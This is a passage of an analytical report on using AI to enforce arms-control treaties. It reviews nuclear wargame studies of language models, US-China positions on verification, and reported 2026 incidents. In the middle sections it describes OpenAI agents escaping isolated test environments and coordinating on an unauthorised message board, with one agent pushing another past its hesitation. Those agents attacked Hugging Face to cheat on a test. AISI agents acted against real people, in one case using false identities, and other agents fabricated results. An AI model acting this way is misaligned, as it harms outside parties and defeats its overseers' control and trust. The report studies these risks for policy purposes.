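An enforcer has to punish violations as well as judge evidence. Punishing a state that may hit back resembles crisis management, and the best-known test of how language models behave in a crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). Payne, of King's College London, had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

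In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected model knew about it.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use on or near a battlefield, were fired in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, two of them because of the accident rule.

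The most important result for an enforcer is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit, but in 17 per cent of games without one. Someone who had tested it only without time limits would have thought it unusually restrained. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure the deadline alone made the difference. But an enforcer would often have to act quickly, since a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within hours.

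The 95 per cent figure warrants caution because it comes from only 21 games, the states were fictional and every game had a winner. The accident rule came into play in 86 per cent of the games. Payne includes the two accidental wars in his figures for GPT-5.2, so his other counts may also include steps that no model chose. He adds that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

Other researchers disagree about where the aggression comes from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from, because strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or end a war. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect the design of the games in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran a border crisis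 between two nuclear powers in which the models could write any move they liked and set their own aims. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side had received extra nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began to use nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that their results can't settle the question. If they are right, Payne's figures reflect his game more than his models. This wouldn't reassure a government much, because an AI enforcer would have the explicit goal of making a state comply. Panda and Reddie's explanation is in one way more hopeful, since developers can change what a model reads.

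Jensen and colleagues reported much milder results than Payne. Their models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers about escalation, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models answered one question at a time, with no opponent to provoke them, and nobody has compared them with human experts on the same scenarios. On arms control, two of the eight models declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time, but the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers reran some of the questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

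None of these studies tested an enforcer, but they suggest that a model's behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about how it will behave in another, which makes it hard to certify an enforcer in advance.

### When agents went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the agents in isolated computer environments and intended them to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online, broke into part of the company's own research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

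The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster, but did not affect customer data or products. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board over a week, 700 of which joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible and delayed some of its training.

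The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, not out of hostility to the company, and no person directed them. Many had wrongly concluded that the scoring software would require more proof than they had, so the attack did not improve their scores. A treaty enforcer would also be trained with rewards for some measurable result. If that result were confirmed violations, the system might learn to confirm violations whether or not they had occurred.

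The incident also weakens the case for running several copies of a system and following the majority, because the copies may not stay independent. In OpenAI's tests, agents that were supposed to work separately instead shared discoveries, divided up the work and took on one another's goals. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems, and it paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

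OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. The first message appeared on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and the alert that exposed the full extent came on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. If a treaty's enforcer began to drift from its mandate, its supervisors might have less than ten weeks to respond.

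Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade the person in charge, who rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

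AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it appear to the agent that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The result of nine runs out of 43 is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave elsewhere, and AISI doesn't present it as one. But METR has also recorded 44 cases, according to The Decoder, in which the big developers' agents made up results, escaped from tests or worked against the people using them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that the companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside the test environments.

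### The case for a narrower enforcer

Defenders of automatic enforcement can reply that all of these were general-purpose agents, most of them in tests that pushed them to find a way round obstacles, and that nobody would build an enforcer like that. The incidents partly support this reply. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Letting an enforcer answer that it can't decide, and never penalising that answer in training, should therefore help. It might not be enough, because AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

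An enforcer could also be much simpler than an agent. A small program that compares a chip's running total with a limit, and withholds a licence when the total is too high, can't plan a break-in. That would remove most of the worry about an enforcer exceeding its mandate. False alarms would still be a problem, and people would have to settle questions that the program can't handle, such as whether two training runs were really one. Penalties would therefore be automatic only for the clearest breaches.

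A simple program is harder to defend if the violator has capable AI agents. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the systems of two technology companies, and OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match them soon. It wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. Treaty members might therefore feel pressure to have a powerful AI defend the simple program, which would bring back the danger they had avoided. They could reduce that danger by letting the defending AI raise an alarm but giving it no means to impose a penalty.

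Defenders also point out that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is improving. OpenAI has promised stricter alignment requirements, tighter isolation and much more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. These measures may well work. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training reinforced it. It discovered this only afterwards, using a monitor it had improved with hindsight. So far, the public evidence that newer methods would have prevented the incident comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

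### What evidence would reassure a rival

If the United States offered China an American-built enforcer and said that it had passed every test, Beijing would want to check for itself. The investigation at OpenAI suggests how difficult that would be. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Greenblatt to investigate a single incident, and they worked at its offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, although they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, which is closer to what a rival government would need.

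Such access would also help the rival fool the system, as with a shared AI inspector. The parties would do better to ask for evidence that stays convincing even when both sides know exactly how the system works.

A trial in which the enforcer issued findings for several years without imposing penalties would provide some of the evidence. Both states would secretly stage violations to see if it noticed, and try to provoke false accusations against each other. Each would learn how well the system works when a state is trying to fool it, which a long record without incidents can't show. The trial couldn't establish an error rate of 1 in 7 million, but it could quickly reveal a much higher one. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the first false alarm would probably come within weeks.

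The simulation studies suggest other tests. The parties could give the enforcer the same evidence with the names of the states swapped, or translated into the other language, and see whether the verdict changed. They could repeat each case many times, as Jensen and colleagues recommend, and add a deadline to see whether the enforcer became harsher. The enforcer should also have to accept an order to stop, even while imposing a penalty it had correctly decided on.

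There may be no adequate test yet for the largest risks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the exercise was fictional. A clean test record would be open to the same doubt, because an enforcer that could recognise a test might act differently once its penalties were real.

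Rival governments could more easily accept an AI enforcer if its worst possible mistake were tolerable. If it could only halt some chips for a week, with compensation already in escrow, both could inspect the limits on its power without fully understanding its reasoning. No test described here could justify the trust needed for an enforcer that could destroy a data centre.

Any test results would apply only to the version of the AI enforcer that the parties had tested. If they froze that version, cheats would have years to study it while their own AI improved. If they updated it, they would need to repeat the trial, and a trial that took several years would probably be out of date by the time it finished.

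## What governments have said and done about AI verification in 2025 and 2026

No government has yet been offered a working AI verification system, so the evidence about what governments would accept is indirect. It consists of what officials have said about checking AI agreements and what they did when they faced similar, smaller questions, such as whether to buy a chip that a rival had designed.

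### Washington: "we can't verify"

In September 2026 David Sacks, a top adviser to President Trump on AI, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down the most advanced AI, and that nobody could check a promise from Beijing. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was reversing "trust, but verify", the Russian proverb Ronald Reagan often repeated during the nuclear talks of the 1980s.

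Taken at face value, Sacks's objection is about observing and judging compliance. He feared that a pause would "hand the whole ball game to China" if China secretly ignored it, and a reliable monitor would answer that fear. His claim that verification is impossible also goes further than the findings of the technical surveys.

Trump has given different reasons. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence". A sensor that caught every Chinese violation would not change this view, because his government expects to win the race.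 The word "globalist" also suggests an objection to outside authority, however good its information.

Trump's position isn't settled, though. On the same trip he said he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

At home, his administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord does not require companies to report to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents either.

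This matters for a treaty because verification usually starts with each state declaring what it has, and a government can't declare training runs that its companies haven't told it about.

US spending also affects how far to believe Sacks. If poor verification were the main obstacle, Washington would have good reason to spend heavily on improving it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal body for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. But testing models is only part of verification, and the intelligence agencies may be spending much more in secret, so the small budget only suggests that poor verification is not the main obstacle.

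### China and the H20 chip

Governments came closest to a real decision about a rival's monitoring hardware in the summer of 2025, over Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed this AI chip for the Chinese market and limited its performance to satisfy American export rules. Washington stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents.

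The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It cited calls by members of Congress for exported chips to report their location, and said American experts had described the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would indeed require location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. A week before the summons, the White House had recommended exploring the same idea in its AI Action Plan.

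In a simple location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the key. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

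Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that hackers would find and use any secret way into a chip. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device that failed after researchers found flaws in it. The US government would have held a spare key to the device. Reber also rejected a comparison with phones that can be found or wiped remotely, because the phone's owner chooses to use those features.

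A few days later Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and reminded readers that they did not have to buy it. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Of the two features that alarmed the regulator, a location check helps someone observe, while a remote shutdown carries out a penalty. The treaty designs in which chips refuse forbidden work, or stop when their licence runs out, depend on something much like a remote shutdown. Beijing objected to even the possibility of one in a commercial product, so it would probably not install one that Washington controlled. A treaty would meet part of Reber's objection, because the state would know about the feature and would have consented to it. But if the state could switch the feature off at will, as a phone's owner can, it would enforce nothing.

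The H20 dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a rival accepts such hardware, but other factors may also have shaped China's response. Washington wanted location checks to catch smugglers, and it offered China nothing similar in return, such as checks on American data centres. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Two weeks before the summons, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim of selling such chips was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Some Chinese officials may have welcomed a security reason for a decision they already wanted to make.

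The distrust is mutual. The United States has kept equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of its telephone networks, largely because of what Beijing might make the company do in future.

China has since moved further from American hardware. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they may buy under licence, because they were trying to "build out their own chip stack", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Whatever the motive, a treaty that relied on Nvidia to build limits into its chips would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. This strengthens Cankaya's case for letting each state use chips from its own factories.

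### What Beijing says about slowing down

Sacks's claim that China had rejected a slowdown is an American account, and Beijing's public statements were less direct. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development, cooperation with China and continued limits on selling it chips. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The ministry rejected Amodei and his terms but left open whether China would slow down if the United States did.

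Before the two leaders met in Washington, Yuyuantantian wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies". This is the old complaint that great powers are exempt from the rules, and the White House accord gives it some support, since nobody can enforce the accord against the companies that signed it. Chinese commentators were more cynical, according to Asia Times (2026). They thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the race, and they expected it to tighten its controls whatever happened.

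On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese customers can rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

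These rules weaken the case for a deal much as American sanctions policy did in Iraq. Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, which gives Beijing little reason to expect that keeping an agreement would end the chip restrictions.

In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that AI threatened the country's political security and could expose its infrastructure to cyberattacks, and he singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The early demonstrations of AI inspectors used Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Chen seems unlikely to let either of them read the files of a Chinese data centre, even in a sealed room.

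### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both sides then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

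China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. According to the White House fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Trump called for nuclear arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China, which the Chinese list doesn't mention. Neither text mentions monitoring or verification.

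An incident channel requires much less of a state than verification does, because the sender decides what to send, but it has the same problems on a smaller scale. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, so it involves the same trade-off between transparency and security as verification.

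Nobody has announced a threshold for what counts as an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no shared definition of an AI incident, so either side could later say that an event did not qualify.

China's domestic arrangements are not ready either. According to Lee and Hedlin, the government has wide authority over its technology companies but no specialised AI safety body, and several agencies share oversight. Many of the most experienced people work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models. So each government would struggle, for different reasons, to vouch for its own companies.

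Bessent set out a slightly larger agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would help with a later treaty, because the parties would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. The exchange may have been acceptable because neither state has to show the other its test results. Bessent added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

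Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the formal models, in which a settlement is hard to reach when each side is optimistic about winning.

### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

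VOA reports that none of the written statements after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing. Until either government publishes the new agreement, the main evidence for it is one American official's television interview.

If Bessent described the principle accurately, it conflicts with automatic military penalties, though this is an inference because neither government has applied it to treaty enforcement. An AI enforcer that could bomb a violator's data centre based on its own finding would be launching a military operation with no human involved. Human signatures on the treaty years earlier would be a poor substitute for a human decision on the day, because Bessent spoke about the launch. A cyberattack on the data centre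 is a less clear case. The principle would not stop an AI from halting a training run, paying out a deposit or recommending an attack to a person.

The understanding also suggests that both leaders already worry about losing political discretion and about a runaway enforcer, two of the newer reasons for refusal. If they won't let AI start major operations by their own armed forces, they are unlikely to let a shared AI start one against them.

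The principle would be very hard to verify. A satellite can record a missile launch but not whether an officer or a program approved it, and an inspector would need access to the other side's command system to find out. A human may also approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He said that China's army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries. The United States is expanding its own use of AI and drones, and on 30 September it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

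### The governments that asked for verification

The most direct official request for AI verification came from countries that do not lead in AI. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch.

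They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders asked for an institution that enables verification, which is less than the body to "verify compliance" that the Tribune describes. Such an institution might only publish methods and train evaluators, leaving each government to reach its own findings. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. The leaders proposed no penalty, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The leaders have asked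 for roughly the powers that governments have handed over before, namely observation and part of the judging.

The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list. No permanent member of the Security Council or state known to have nuclear weapons had signed. The statement remained open for other leaders to sign.

Great-power exemption may explain some absences, but not all of them. Japan and South Korea have no veto to protect. Britain funds AISI, so it is unlikely to object to testing itself, and it may have wanted to stay close to Washington.

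The signatures are weak evidence that states would accept enforcement against themselves. Few of the 20 countries have companies near the frontier of AI, so most of their governments were asking for inspections of other countries' companies. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that the risks "cross borders", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That is a good reason for a small state to want monitoring, but it doesn't show that the state would submit to a penalty. Some signatories do have leverage. The Netherlands could help enforce a treaty by stopping exports from ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

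China and the United States have each been gathering partners on AI. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia. Either group could write verification rules, but the rival power would probably see its inspectors as partisan.

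### How far to trust the stated reasons

Governments often give the reason that sounds best, and nearly every episode has another plausible explanation.

| Episode | Reason it suggests | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks: "we can't verify" | Distrust of any finding about China | The wish to keep the American lead |
| Trump on "globalist regulation" | Expecting to win; dislike of outside authority | Domestic politics, or bargaining before talks |
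| China's summons of Nvidia | Fear of espionage and of a remote off switch | Help for Chinese chipmakers |
| Yuyuantantian's condition | Great-power exemption | A way to put off talks |
| Understanding on human control | Loss of discretion; runaway enforcer | A cheap result for a summit |
| Great powers' absence from the joint statement | Great-power exemption | Dislike of the forum |

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a government's views than speeches. China discouraged its companies from buying chips that many of them wanted, which makes its distrust of American hardware the best-supported reason in the table, even if protecting its own industry was part of the motive. Neither side has had to give up anything so far under the understanding on human control. Sacks's remark also required no sacrifice, and "we can't verify" is convenient to say because it blames both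 the technology and the rival. The test-ban treaty is a reason not to take that claim at face value, since better sensors did not win over the senators who had other objections.

However, a government's refusal in 2026 is weak evidence of what it would do if the technology worked. Most of the designs are still prototypes or proposals, so officials are sensible not to stake national security on them.

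A small offer could distinguish these motives. Suppose Washington and Beijing were each asked to install network taps at one declared data centre, with no penalties attached. The taps would be built from simple parts that both governments had inspected. If the taps worked and Washington still refused to discuss a treaty, that would suggest Sacks's reason was not the main one. If Beijing refused to install them even though its own engineers had made half the parts, its objection would be to monitoring in general and not only to American chips. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
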